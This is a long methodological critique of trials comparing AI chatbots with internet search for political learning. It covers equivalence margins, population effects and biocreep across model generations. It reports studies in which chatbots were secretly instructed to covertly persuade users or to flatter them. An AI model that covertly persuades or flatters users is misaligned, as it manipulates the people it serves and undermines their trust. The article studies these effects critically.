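| Reasoning score | 2.82 | 2.85 | 0.77 | −0.03 (−0.28 to +0.22) |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. The researchers correctly report that they found no evidence for their predictions, but also conclude that the results "indicate no differences" in learning. The first interval is compatible with chatbot users listing 15% fewer new arguments than search users, or 30% more. The study set no equivalence margin, and its planned sample was large enough to detect only a moderate difference, of about half a standard deviation or larger.

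The trial also lacked a group that looked nothing up. Most participants didn't repeat the arguments they had given before the task, so they might have listed two or three new ones afterward even without researching anything. The chatbot users also spent 46% longer on the task, so similar scores could mean that they learned more slowly.

### The UK survey

Luettgau and colleagues first surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. According to their abstract, as many as 13% of eligible voters had used conversational AI in the week before the election to seek information relevant to their vote. The questionnaire supports a looser claim, because it covered the previous four weeks and "UK current affairs or political issues", with the election as one example.

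The same survey also asked adults which sources they had used that month to find out about politics and current affairs. Only 9% chose AI chatbots, compared with 29% for internet search and 54% for television. Of the chatbot users, 87% thought the answers seemed accurate, but they couldn't have reported mistakes they didn't notice.

### What the trial measured

For the main trial, the researchers recruited a separate sample through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned 584 people to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and 563 to use internet search. The chatbots were older models without web search. One of the paper's nine authors works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

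The four topics were climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each participant researched two of them, chosen at random, and rated statements on all four before and after. Ratings on the other two topics served as a control, because they showed how much people's ratings change when they only answer the questions twice.

The main outcome is discernment, the gap between how strongly people agree with true statements and how strongly they agree with false ones. Write G for that gap. The benefit of research is then

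B = (change in G on researched topics) − (change in G on unresearched topics)

and the trial's comparison of the two tools is B for chatbot users minus B for search users. A positive difference favours the chatbots.

Research improved discernment by an average of 0.26 across both groups, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32. The improvement was 0.02 larger with chatbots than with search, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

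These figures are in log-odds, the statistical model's units, not points on the 7-point rating scale. People rated true statements about one point higher than false ones, which is a gap of 0.67 in log-odds. By this rough conversion, research widened the gap by about 0.4 points.

Discernment wouldn't change if chatbots raised agreement with true and false statements equally. Luettgau and colleagues plot agreement with each kind of statement separately, but they report the difference between chatbots and search only for the two combined.

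### An interval that encloses the region

The researchers specified a region of practical equivalence of ±0.05 in advance. This is fairly strict, since 0.05 is about a fifth of the benefit of research, or less than a tenth of a point on the rating scale. The paper doesn't explain why they chose it.

Luettgau and colleagues then support their finding of no difference by pointing out that the interval, −0.09 to 0.13, "fully encloses" the region from −0.05 to 0.05. But the rule requires the interval to lie inside the region. At the researchers' own margin, the trial is inconclusive. The chatbots may have been worse than search by more than 0.05, better by more than 0.05, or practically the same.

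The reversed rule can't be right, because weak trials satisfy it most easily. A trial with 20 participants would produce an interval wide enough to enclose almost any region.

The other comparisons have the same problem:

| Outcome | Effect of research | Chatbot minus search | Verdict at ±0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in true over false statements | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) | Undecided |
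| Agreement with distrust over trust statements | −0.08 (−0.17 to 0.01) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | Undecided |
| Agreement with progressive over conservative views | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | Undecided |
| Crossing the midpoint on political views | −0.07 (−0.16 to 0.03) | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.13) | Undecided |

Researching a topic had no clear effect on trust or on whether participants crossed the midpoint, so we can learn little about those outcomes from comparing two ways of researching it.

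Luettgau and colleagues' second argument is that a statistical model that allowed chatbots and search to have different effects predicted the data no better than one that didn't. Like a non-significant test, this result doesn't rule out a small difference. Individual ratings vary a great deal for other reasons, so accounting for a small difference between the tools would hardly improve predictions of them. The researchers report the same pattern for each family of chatbots, but each family had only about a third of the chatbot users, so those comparisons are even less precise.

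### The sample that ±0.05 would need

The researchers did no formal power analysis and chose a sample size similar to those in earlier studies. Their interval extends 0.11 on either side of the estimate. Since its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, reducing 0.11 to 0.05 would take (0.11 / 0.05)² = 4.8 times as many people, or about 5,500. Even then, the trial would pass only if the estimate were exactly zero.

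A realistic plan has to allow for chance variation in the estimate. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.056 with 1,147 people. For an 80% chance of passing two one-sided tests when the tools are truly equal, the total number of people is roughly

N = 1,147 × [0.056 × (1.645 + 1.28) / 0.05]²

which comes to about 12,000. The 1.645 is for a 90% interval. The 1.28 replaces the more familiar 0.84 because the trial can fail at either end, so each end gets half of the 20% risk.

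With a 95% interval and a 90% chance of passing, the number of participants needed rises to about 19,000. If the true difference were 0.02, as estimated, even the less demanding plan would need about 25,000. Asking each participant about more statements might reduce these numbers somewhat.

### Keeping half the benefit of research

A more lenient standard is that chatbots should keep at least half of the benefit of research. The fixed-margin method takes the lower end of the interval for that benefit, 0.19, and halves it to give a margin of 0.095. The lower limit for chatbot minus search is −0.09, just above −0.095, so the trial meets this standard.

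It passes so narrowly that rounding could reverse the result. Before rounding, the published −0.09 could have been anything from −0.095 to −0.085, and half of the 0.19 could have been as low as 0.0925. Also, nobody set this margin before the trial, so it can't replace the researchers' margin of 0.05.

The 0.26 is also an average over chatbot and search users, while a margin should be based on the benefit of search alone. The published coefficients imply a benefit of about 0.25 for search and 0.27 for chatbots. By a rough calculation, the interval for search alone starts at about 0.17. Half of that gives a margin of slightly over 0.08, which the trial narrowly fails to meet.

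The fixed-margin method is probably too strict here, because the benefit and the difference come from the same people in the same weeks. The synthesis method gives a clearer answer. The chatbots' benefit minus half of search's is 0.27 − 0.125, or about 0.145, with a rough 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.24. The whole interval is above zero, so the chatbots kept more than half of search's benefit, and by the same calculation at least about two-thirds.

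That is a respectable result, though losing up to a third of the benefit might still matter.

### The printed priors

These calculations take the published intervals at face value, but the prior gives some reason for caution. According to the methods section, the prior for each coefficient is the product of two random quantities, one normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other half-normal (a normal distribution folded at zero) with a scale of 0.1. The product has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

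If that is correct, the model's prior alone gave a probability above 99% that chatbots and search differed by less than 0.05, which would have satisfied the equivalence rule without any data.

The published results don't fit this prior. The interval for chatbot minus search implies a posterior standard deviation of about 0.056, more than five times that of the prior. Because the prior is centred on zero, data that point to a value near zero should make the posterior narrower than the prior.

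The simplest explanation is a misprint. Alternatively, the model may have used a single scale for all the coefficients, and the large gap between ratings of true and false statements would then have stretched that scale. This would make the prior wider, but it would still pull the chatbot–search difference towards zero and narrow its interval. Rerunning the analysis with broader priors would show how much this matters, but the paper doesn't report such a check.

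### Could the trial have detected harm?

The unresearched topics are among the best features of the design because they show that the trial could detect learning and that both tools produced it.

A difference in how much the two tools taught people is harder to detect, because it is smaller and comes from comparing separate groups of people. With a standard error of 0.056, the trial had at least an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the true difference was about 0.16 or larger, which is 60% of the average benefit of research. If chatbots had taught people half as much as search did, the trial would have missed the difference about four times in ten.

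Some of the statements may also have weakened the measure. The researchers count "Today, 50% of UK energy is already provided by renewables" as true, but that figure is about right for electricity and far too high for energy as a whole. Some scientists have claimed that lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, but the researchers count a statement reporting this as false. Participants who learn the facts may score lower on these statements, which reduces the measured benefit of accurate sources and can hide differences between good and poor ones.

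The second study, with 1,711 different participants, included versions of GPT-4o told to persuade or flatter the user, which might have tested whether the measures could detect harm. The difference in discernment between these versions and the ordinary one was 0.03 (interval −0.06 to 0.12).

Luettgau and colleagues favour the reassuring reading, which is that chatbots inform people even when instructed to do something else. They suggest that developers' existing safeguards may be enough to keep the average effect on knowledge neutral. The interval excludes a loss of more than 0.06, about a quarter of the benefit of research in the main trial.

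The less reassuring reading is that the chatbots' instructions were unlikely to cause much harm of the kind the trial measured. The persuasive chatbot had to argue for a set of five opinions, such as that prison sentences should be harsher, using only accurate information and without deceiving the user. If it followed those instructions, it was unlikely to lower anyone's score on factual statements. The flattering chatbot had no such restriction. It was told to say what users wanted to hear and treat them as experts, and its instructions included each user's answers to ten belief questions. But the published figure combines the two versions, so a harmless persuasive version could partly hide harm from the flattering one.

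The second reading is more convincing. The study provides some evidence that a chatbot can argue for a political position without making people worse at judging facts, as long as what it says is true. It provides no evidence about a chatbot that gets the facts wrong. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o couldn't change opinions, because the analysis averaged over the opposing sides that the persuasive version took.

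Nobody in this second study used a search engine, but the paper's discussion describes chatbots as matching search "even when the chatbots were prompted to be persuasive or sycophantic". That claim combines a comparison of instructed with ordinary chatbots in this study and a comparison of ordinary chatbots with search in another, so it is more uncertain than either one.

### What the trial supports

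Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one country, one election, four issues and short sessions, with a small number of models, none of them known for strong political bias. More biased models might have changed beliefs more. They describe their search condition as free of AI, although most search engines now offer AI summaries, and they note that newer chatbots can usually search the web. They therefore present the trial as a baseline for later work. The AI Security Institute adds in its public summary that models' behaviour changes with each release, so the pattern may change.

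The paper's title is *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. The trial provides good evidence for the first half, that conversational AI increases political knowledge. For the chatbot group alone, the benefit of research was about 0.27, with a rough interval from 0.19 to 0.35, so people who used these chatbots became better at telling true statements from false on the topics they researched.

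The data do not fully support the second half. The Institute likewise reports in its summary that knowledge increased "to almost exactly the same extent" with both tools, which describes the two estimates but omits their uncertainty. It would be more accurate to say that these chatbots improved political knowledge by at least about two-thirds as much as search did, and possibly by more. They also saved people about two minutes out of twenty.

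## From trial participants to the population

Everyone in the UK trial had to research a topic, with either a chatbot or a search engine. In ordinary life, some people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have searched, some would have asked a friend or a doctor, and some would not have looked anything up. Even if a chatbot session informs people exactly as well as a search, the public may therefore be better or worse informed than it would have been without chatbots.

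### What chatbot use replaces

The average effect per conversation depends on what each conversation displaces. Let w_S, w_F and w_0 be the shares of conversations that replace a search, a question to a friend, and nothing at all. As before, N, C and P are the average scores with the chatbot, with search and after a placebo conversation, which stands in for looking up nothing. F is the average after asking a friend. The effect is then

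Δ = w_S × (N − C) + w_F × (N − F) + w_0 × (N − P)

In an invented example, the chatbot users average 60 on the quiz for one vaccine topic and 48 for another that is the subject of many online rumours.

| What people would otherwise have done | Share | First topic: score otherwise | Chatbot minus that | Rumour topic: score otherwise | Chatbot minus that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searched | 50% | 66 | −6 | 49 | −1 |
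| Asked a friend | 20% | 58 | +2 | 53 | −5 |
| Looked up nothing | 30% | 55 | +5 | 55 | −7 |
| Weighted effect | | | −1.1 | | −3.6 |

With δ = 5, the chatbot should fail against search on the first topic and pass on the second. But it does more than three times as much damage on the second, because half of its users would otherwise have stayed away from the rumours or heard fewer of them. The overall effect depends on the shares as well as the scores. If only 20% of conversations on the first topic replaced a search, 30% replaced a friend and 50% replaced nothing, the chatbot would raise scores by 1.9 points.

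The formula is simplified in two ways. It uses the same N for every row, but people who would have looked up nothing may be less interested and learn less from a chatbot, so N should be a separate average for each row. It also leaves out people who ask a chatbot and then search anyway. For them, the right comparison is between using both tools and using search alone, which a trial can't make if it forbids the chatbot group to search.

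The best current data on displacement come from browsing records. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked browsing on US households' desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. When 1,008 households began using ChatGPT regularly, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for about a month. After 20 to 30 weeks, their searches had fallen by about 39% of their earlier average, compared with households that had not yet started. But people choose when to start using ChatGPT, perhaps because they have a new project or are looking for a job, so ChatGPT may not have caused the fall.

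Shi and colleagues also used a change that households didn't choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Compared with people who had used Gemini, the newly eligible households used ChatGPT more afterwards, with no detectable overall change in their conventional searches. But households that had searched little before cut their searches by 35.8%, a difference that a single national figure for w_S would hide.

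Other studies disagree about how much chatbots replace existing sources of information. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of earlier chatbots in which searches stayed level for about five months after adoption and then fell by 21.7%. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found a brief rise in searching and a lasting rise in the number of websites people visited. Among its 308 Chrome users, most chatbot use was in browsing sessions that also included a search. CNTI's *Chatbots for News* (2026), an interview study, found that most users add chatbots to their existing sources instead of replacing them.

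Browsing records can't show which questions people would otherwise have asked a friend, or not asked at all. Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed users of AI search in September 2025, and 30% of those aged 18 to 34 said they often or always used AI search instead of seeking advice from a healthcare professional. In trials of health chatbots, the comparison with a professional may therefore deserve considerable weight.

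None of these studies gives the three shares for questions about vaccines or elections. Researchers could estimate them by making a chatbot unavailable to consenting users at random moments and recording what they do instead.

### How much of it is political

Politics makes up a small share of chatbot use, though the figure depends on what counts as political. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025. That count includes practical requests, such as help with a complaint to a government agency, and the conversations aren't a representative sample. According to *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, politics accounts for about half a percent of US conversations with Claude, and only 3% of those end in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by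 about 20% in states that held primaries in May.

Counting people instead of conversations gives larger figures. An October 2026 survey of 5,273 US adults found that 8% were using chatbots to learn about that year's elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Luettgau and colleagues put the share in Britain at up to 13% of eligible voters in 2024.

Even if only a small share of chatbot messages are political, their number could be large. ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to OpenAI figures that Zu cites. If half a percent were political, that would be 90 million a week.

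### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most persuasion experiments guarantee that a political conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla removed that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the field experiment mentioned earlier. They emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a custom-built chatbot, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

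- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so only where the subject fitted naturally, in a sentence or two, and at most once per conversation.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions.
- **One overt conversation (632 people).** These people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Then, in the final survey, a chatbot openly argued against their view.

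In the final survey, the first two groups had a placebo conversation about autumn. The researchers measured the covert effect before these conversations and the overt effect after them.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude scale, standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Yes-or-no item, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

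The yes-or-no figures come from a later analysis that treated one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month.

The overt conversation also served as a positive control. It changed attitudes substantially in the same population and on the same questions, so insensitive measures can't explain the small covert effect.

Only movement towards the chatbot's side counts as harm here, so the upper limits of the intervals determine which margins the trial supports. On the attitude scale, the interval rules out an effect of 0.07 standard deviations or more, so the trial would pass with δ at 0.1 but not at 0.05. On the yes-or-no item, it rules out a shift of 4 points but not one of 3. A regulator who thinks in standard deviations may find this very reassuring, but one concerned with close elections may not, because many elections are decided by less than 3 points.

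The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story and conversation suggestions to every participant's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

The rarity of covert persuasion explains only part of the gap between the covert and overt effects. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If those conversations had worked as well as the overt one, the average effect would have been about 0.36 × 0.51 = 0.18, over five times what Velez and colleagues found. Dividing the observed effect by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 for the people the persuasion reached. Covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about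 basic income, compared with 212 in the overt one, and often took place days or weeks before the survey.

To predict effects on a population from a survey experiment, researchers have to correct for how often people have the conversation outside the experiment and how closely it resembles the one tested. Multiplying the measured effect by the number of chatbot users wrongly assumes that every user has the conversation and that it matches the one tested.

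Covert persuasion also had a downside for the persuader. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.13 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11). The number of messages they sent didn't detectably change.

Persuasion was probably easier in this study than usual because few people have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Other features made it harder: the instructions were restrained, nobody had trained the models to persuade, and participants knew they might see persuasive material. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect on attitudes to basic income lasted.

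The comparison was with an ordinary chatbot, so the result doesn't show how either version compares with search. It also provides little evidence about factual errors, because a chatbot has to wait for a suitable moment in the conversation to persuade someone, but it can give a wrong answer as soon as someone asks when the polls close.

### Use that grows because the tool is faster

A trial usually gives each person one session, or the same amount of time with each tool. Outside the trial, people may ask more questions if chatbots make asking easier. Suppose someone looks up four things a month with search and picks up a false belief 5% of the time. With a chatbot, the same person asks ten questions a month and picks up a false belief 4% of the time. The chatbot is safer per question, but false beliefs double from 0.2 to 0.4 a month. Correct answers also rise, from 3.8 to 9.6, so whether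 the person is better off depends on how serious the errors are.

Some evidence suggests that people do get through more. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing data from US home computers from 2021 to 2024. Households that adopted ChatGPT spent as long as before on productive tasks, such as education and job searches, and more time on leisure. The economists' model implies that adopters became 76% to 176% more efficient at the productive tasks, and so did more in the same time. That estimate depends on the model because the browsing data measure time spent, not what people achieved.

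### Errors that millions of people share

Two tools can have the same average error but very different worst cases. Suppose a million people ask for the voter registration deadline, and each tool gives a wrong answer 5% of the time.

With the first tool, each person's error is independent of everyone else's. About 50,000 people get the wrong date, give or take a few hundred, and the chance that more than 100,000 do is practically zero. The second tool gives everyone the same answer, so the expected number of people with the wrong date is still 50,000, but there is a 5% chance that all million have it. Across 20 such questions, the chance of at least one error shared by everyone is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

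Real tools fall between these extremes. Chatbots vary their answers, and search engines show many people the same top results. If p is the average error rate and ρ is the correlation between two people's errors on the same question, then with millions of users the share who are wrong varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about

√(p × (1 − p) × ρ)

With p = 5%, this is about 2 percentage points when ρ is 0.01 and about 15 when ρ is 0.5.

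Shared errors are worse than scattered ones in some respects. Friends who all asked the same model can't correct each other, and a million people with the wrong deadline could change an election. But a shared error is also easier to notice, and a developer can fix it for everyone at once if someone spots it in time. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the day before the US midterms that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong.

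A trial is more likely to find errors confined to a few topics if it covers more topics, but adding participants doesn't help. If a chatbot misleads everyone on one topic in twenty, a trial needs 59 randomly chosen topics for a 95% chance of including at least one where this happens, whether it has 400 participants or 40,000. It is cheaper to put thousands of questions to the chatbot directly, each in several wordings, and count how often it gives the same wrong answer. A trial can then measure how much people believe those answers.

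### Fewer sources, and effects that pass between people

Chatbot users see fewer original sources. Shi and colleagues found that people went on to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Sessions and queries are different units, and many ChatGPT sessions don't involve looking anything up, but the gap is large. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers were also less varied than traditional search results.

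This doesn't necessarily concentrate attention on fewer websites. When people did leave ChatGPT for another site, their visits were spread more widely across the web than visits from Google. Each household's visits from ChatGPT were no more varied than its visits from Google, which suggests that different households were visiting different specialist sites.

In the longer term, websites may lose the visitors who pay for them or contribute to them. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites a field experiment in which Google's AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and an estimate that they reduced Wikipedia page views by about 15%. If sources deteriorate, chatbots and search will both get worse. A trial that compares the two would not detect this decline, because it affects both groups.

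A standard trial also assumes that one participant's beliefs don't depend on which tool other people use, but people repeat what they learn. Suppose using a chatbot instead of search lowers a person's score by 4 points, and living among people who all use it lowers the score by another 6, because they pass on its mistakes. In a small trial, both groups have the same kinds of friends and neighbours, so the measured difference is 4 points, which is within an equivalence margin of 5. If the whole country switched to the chatbot, scores would fall by 10 points. Friends can also have the opposite effect, if they are well informed and correct the chatbot's errors.

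### Averages that hide harm to some people

Suppose a chatbot raises quiz scores by 2 points for 80% of its users and lowers them by 12 points for the other 20%, perhaps because it works badly in their language. The average effect is −0.8 points, well within an equivalence margin of 5 points.

Jaidka and Furniturewala's experiment on political news, *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, shows how this can happen. It tested about 900 people in the US and India, in English, Spanish and Hindi. Some read a list of news articles, and others talked to a chatbot that drew on articles found by either ChatGPT or Google News. The effects below are differences from a plain Google News list, in standard deviations. The figures for men combine the published coefficients.

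| Outcome | Group | Chatbot with ChatGPT's articles | Chatbot with Google's articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political knowledge | Everyone | +0.41 | +0.33 |
| | Women | +0.62 | +0.75 |
| | Men | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| Telling true from false | Everyone | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| | Women | +0.09 | +0.19 |
| | Men | −0.33 | −0.18 |

On average, people learned similar amounts from the two chatbots. But women learned more than men from both, and the gap was much wider with the chatbot fed Google's articles. The ChatGPT-fed chatbot also made men, but not women, worse at recognising misinformation.

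One of the study's tables labels the misinformation measure "susceptibility", which would turn the harm into a benefit, while another labels it "discernment". The second label is probably right, because *The News with ChatGPT*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports lower discernment among people who used the chatbot. The estimates for each gender are also imprecise. Women gained more knowledge than men from both chatbots, so if they started out behind, the knowledge gap would have narrowed, even though the title refers to wider gender gaps.

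Researchers who fear harm to a particular group should name that group in advance and require the chatbot to pass within it as well as overall. With δ = 5, this takes about 340 members of the group in each arm. If the group makes up a fifth of the population, each arm needs about 1,700 people, unless the researchers recruit extra members of the group. Testing for a significant difference between groups is not a substitute, because detecting a difference between two equal halves of the sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

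A chatbot's effect on the population also depends on who uses it. Blank and colleagues found that younger and richer households adopted ChatGPT faster, and that the gap in adoption was growing. A chatbot that informs all its users equally well could therefore still widen the knowledge gap between rich and poor.

### Designs that measure more of the effect

**Cluster randomisation** assigns whole towns, schools or workplaces to a condition, so that people who talk to each other mostly use the same tool. The difference between groups then includes much of what people pass on. The cost is a larger sample, because neighbours resemble each other. The required number rises by a factor of

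1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of participants per town and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between towns. With 50 people per town and an ICC of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so 340 people per group become about 670, from 14 towns. Researchers can also vary the share of each town that gets the chatbot. If people without it score lower in towns where most of their neighbours have it, its errors are spreading.

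Adding towns doesn't solve the problem of shared errors, because every town in the chatbot group may be using the same model.

**Encouragement designs** suit tools that researchers can't forbid. A random half of the participants get a free subscription or regular reminders, but everyone can use whatever they like. The people who respond use the tool in place of whatever it would normally replace, so the comparison already gives each alternative the right weight, and researchers don't need to estimate w_S, w_F and w_0 separately.

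Suppose encouragement raises regular chatbot use from 40% to 60% of participants and lowers the average score by 0.6 points. Instrumental variable estimation then gives a loss of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 points among the people who became regular users because of the encouragement, and this is the figure to compare with δ. Dividing by 0.2 also makes the confidence interval five times as wide, so matching the precision of an ordinary trial takes 25 times as many people, or 8,500 per group instead of 340.

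Developers could provide the same kind of evidence with little extra work by releasing new features to randomly chosen regions first. In February 2025, OpenAI extended web search to everyone without an account on the same day, so Shi and colleagues had to use Gemini users as a comparison.

Long follow-up can reveal harm that builds up and benefits that fade. Over months, however, developers update their models and people in the comparison group start using chatbots. Researchers can keep one version running throughout, which gives a clear result, but the public may no longer be using that version when the trial ends. Or they can study access to the service as its developer changes it, which is closer to what the public experiences but can't show which version caused any harm. They need to choose between these designs before the trial starts and, in either case, record which version produced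 each conversation.

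## Repeated comparisons across generations of models

By the time researchers publish a belief trial, the developer may have replaced the chatbot they tested. The easiest way to check the replacement is to compare it with the previous version. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to switch, because users of the old version will get the new one. But if researchers make only this comparison for ten replacements in a row, they will not have compared the latest model with search, a leaflet or anything else outside the series.

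### How small losses add up

In the UK trial, researching a topic improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26 on the log-odds scale, and the researchers' margin was 0.05. If an original chatbot provided this whole benefit and each of its five successors were 0.05 worse than the model before, the fifth successor would provide a benefit of only 0.01.

| Model | Loss against the previous model | Benefit left | Share of the original benefit |
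| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | | 0.26 | 100% |
| First successor | 0.05 | 0.21 | 81% |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.16 | 62% |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.11 | 42% |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.06 | 23% |
| Fifth | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4% |

Each successor is worse than the model before it by no more than the margin, but the fifth teaches people almost nothing. This is the extreme case of biocreep, and it is very unlikely. With a 95% interval, a model that is worse than its predecessor by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance of five such models passing in a row is about one in 100 million.

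Models with smaller losses are much more likely to pass. At the UK trial's precision, a trial would need about 15,000 people to give an equally good model a 90% chance of passing. A model that is 0.02 worse would pass that trial about half the time, and the losses from thirteen such models would add up to the whole 0.26.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad model will pass. If a developer tests 20 candidates that are all worse by exactly the margin, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

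### Simulated chains of drug trials

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated chains of 11 drug trials to find out when biocreep happens. The first trial compared a drug with placebo. In each of the other ten, a new drug had to keep at least half the benefit of the current standard drug. The first drug worked. Patients on placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients taking it. A drug counted as ineffective if this ratio was 1.10 or lower. They drew the later drugs at random, so some were better and some worse.

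They varied the quality of the new drugs and ran each combination 1,000 times. The table gives the share of chains that approved at least one ineffective drug, for the combination where that share was highest. "Events" are the bad outcomes, and trials with more of them are more precise.

| What happened in the chain | 100 events per trial | 500 events per trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each drug's effect stayed constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
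| Effects varied randomly between trials | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Effects declined steadily | 16.3% | 10.2% |
| Effects declined, and new drugs tracked the current standard | 23.3% | – |
| Effects declined, and the analysis ignored uncertainty about the comparator | 30.7% | – |
| All three problems together | 44.0% | – |

(The paper's text gives 48% as the worst case, but the highest figure in its results is 44.0%.)

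When effects stayed constant, creep was rare. In six of the nine combinations with small trials, fewer than 1% of chains approved an ineffective drug. In the combination the researchers describe in most detail, the standard drug's effect rose and fell over the chain instead of declining.

To make effects decline, they assumed that the drugs worked in only some patients, whose share fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. This could happen if people stopped volunteering for trials once they had found a drug that worked. The decline violates the constancy assumption, so the analysis overestimated the comparator's remaining benefit. Larger trials can't correct that error, so five times as many events reduced the worst rate only from 16.3% to 10.2%.

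In one combination, chains were more likely to approve an ineffective drug when the first trial overestimated the original drug's effect by more. The true ratio for that drug was about 1.5, but the first trial's estimate was about 1.93 in the 19 chains that approved an ineffective drug and 1.74 in the others. Both estimates are too high, probably because a chain could begin only if the first drug had clearly beaten placebo. The first ineffective drug tended to appear late, at a median position of the ninth trial.

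When effects were constant, choosing the comparator strategically made surprisingly little difference to how often creep occurred. Creep was about as common when researchers picked the approved drug that gave an ineffective new drug its best chance as when they picked the one with the best estimated effect.

The fourth row of the table is probably the most relevant to AI, because developers usually build a new model with much of the data and many of the methods they used for the last one. In one combination, when the new drugs were all very similar and slightly weaker than the original drug, no chain approved an ineffective drug. When the new drugs were instead slightly weaker than the standard drug at the time, 23.3% of chains approved an ineffective drug. But when new drugs varied widely in quality, there was less creep if their quality tracked the standard.

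Suppose that, on the vaccine quiz, candidate models score on average 1 point lower than the current one, and the developer tests each candidate with 340 people per group and δ = 5. If candidates vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the trial stops many of the worst ones and passes most of the good ones. The average model that passes is then 0.1 points worse than its predecessor, so scores fall by about 1 point over ten generations. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, the candidates differ too little for the trial to filter them well. The average model that passes is then 0.9 points worse, and scores fall by about 9 points over ten generations.

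Steady small losses are therefore more dangerous than occasional bad models. A developer could cause such losses by pushing every generation in the same direction. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

### Evidence from real drug trials

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, examined the results of actual trials rather than simulating them under chosen assumptions. They searched a US government register for non-inferiority trials from 2000 to 2007 and obtained results for 63 of the 74 completed trials that met their criteria. On average, the new treatments did better than the old ones. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that a decline is "not imminent, at least on average".

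That is good evidence against a general decline, but creep could still have occurred in particular fields. The trials covered many diseases and did not form chains, so the average could hide a decline in one field. A comparison between two active treatments also can't show whether both have become less effective relative to placebo. And the results of the other 11 completed trials may have been worse.

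In their later study of 174 trials, described earlier, Gladstone and Vach simulated how well typical margins keep out inferior treatments. The result depended heavily on how many of the new treatments were worse than the old ones. When half were worse, 36% of the treatments that passed were worse, and when 84% were worse, the figure rose to 68%. The register results suggest that drug trials in those years were closer to the first case. The same may not be true of chatbots' effects on beliefs, which developers may not be trying to improve.

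In addition to M1 and M2, Gladstone and Vach propose requiring that most of the treatments that pass under a margin be no worse than the old one. The widely varying models in the quiz example match their middle scenario. With δ = 5 and 340 people per group, about 55% of the models that passed would be worse than their predecessors, so this margin fails the requirement. With δ = 2 and 2,100 people per group, about 34% would be worse.

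### Chains of medical devices

US regulation of medical devices allows much longer chains, often without any trials. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell many kinds of device after showing the FDA that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way. Some chains go back to devices that were on sale before Congress passed the current law in 1976, and whose manufacturers never had to show that the devices were safe or effective.

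Unlike in a non-inferiority trial, the manufacturer usually doesn't have to test the device on patients, and there is no numerical margin. The procedure quickly gets patients minor improvements that hardly need a clinical trial, such as a new handle on a surgical instrument. But the FDA also used the procedure to clear DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal surfaces that rubbed against each other. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. This case shows that a series of equivalence decisions can end in a harmful product, though not how often that happens.

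### Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor

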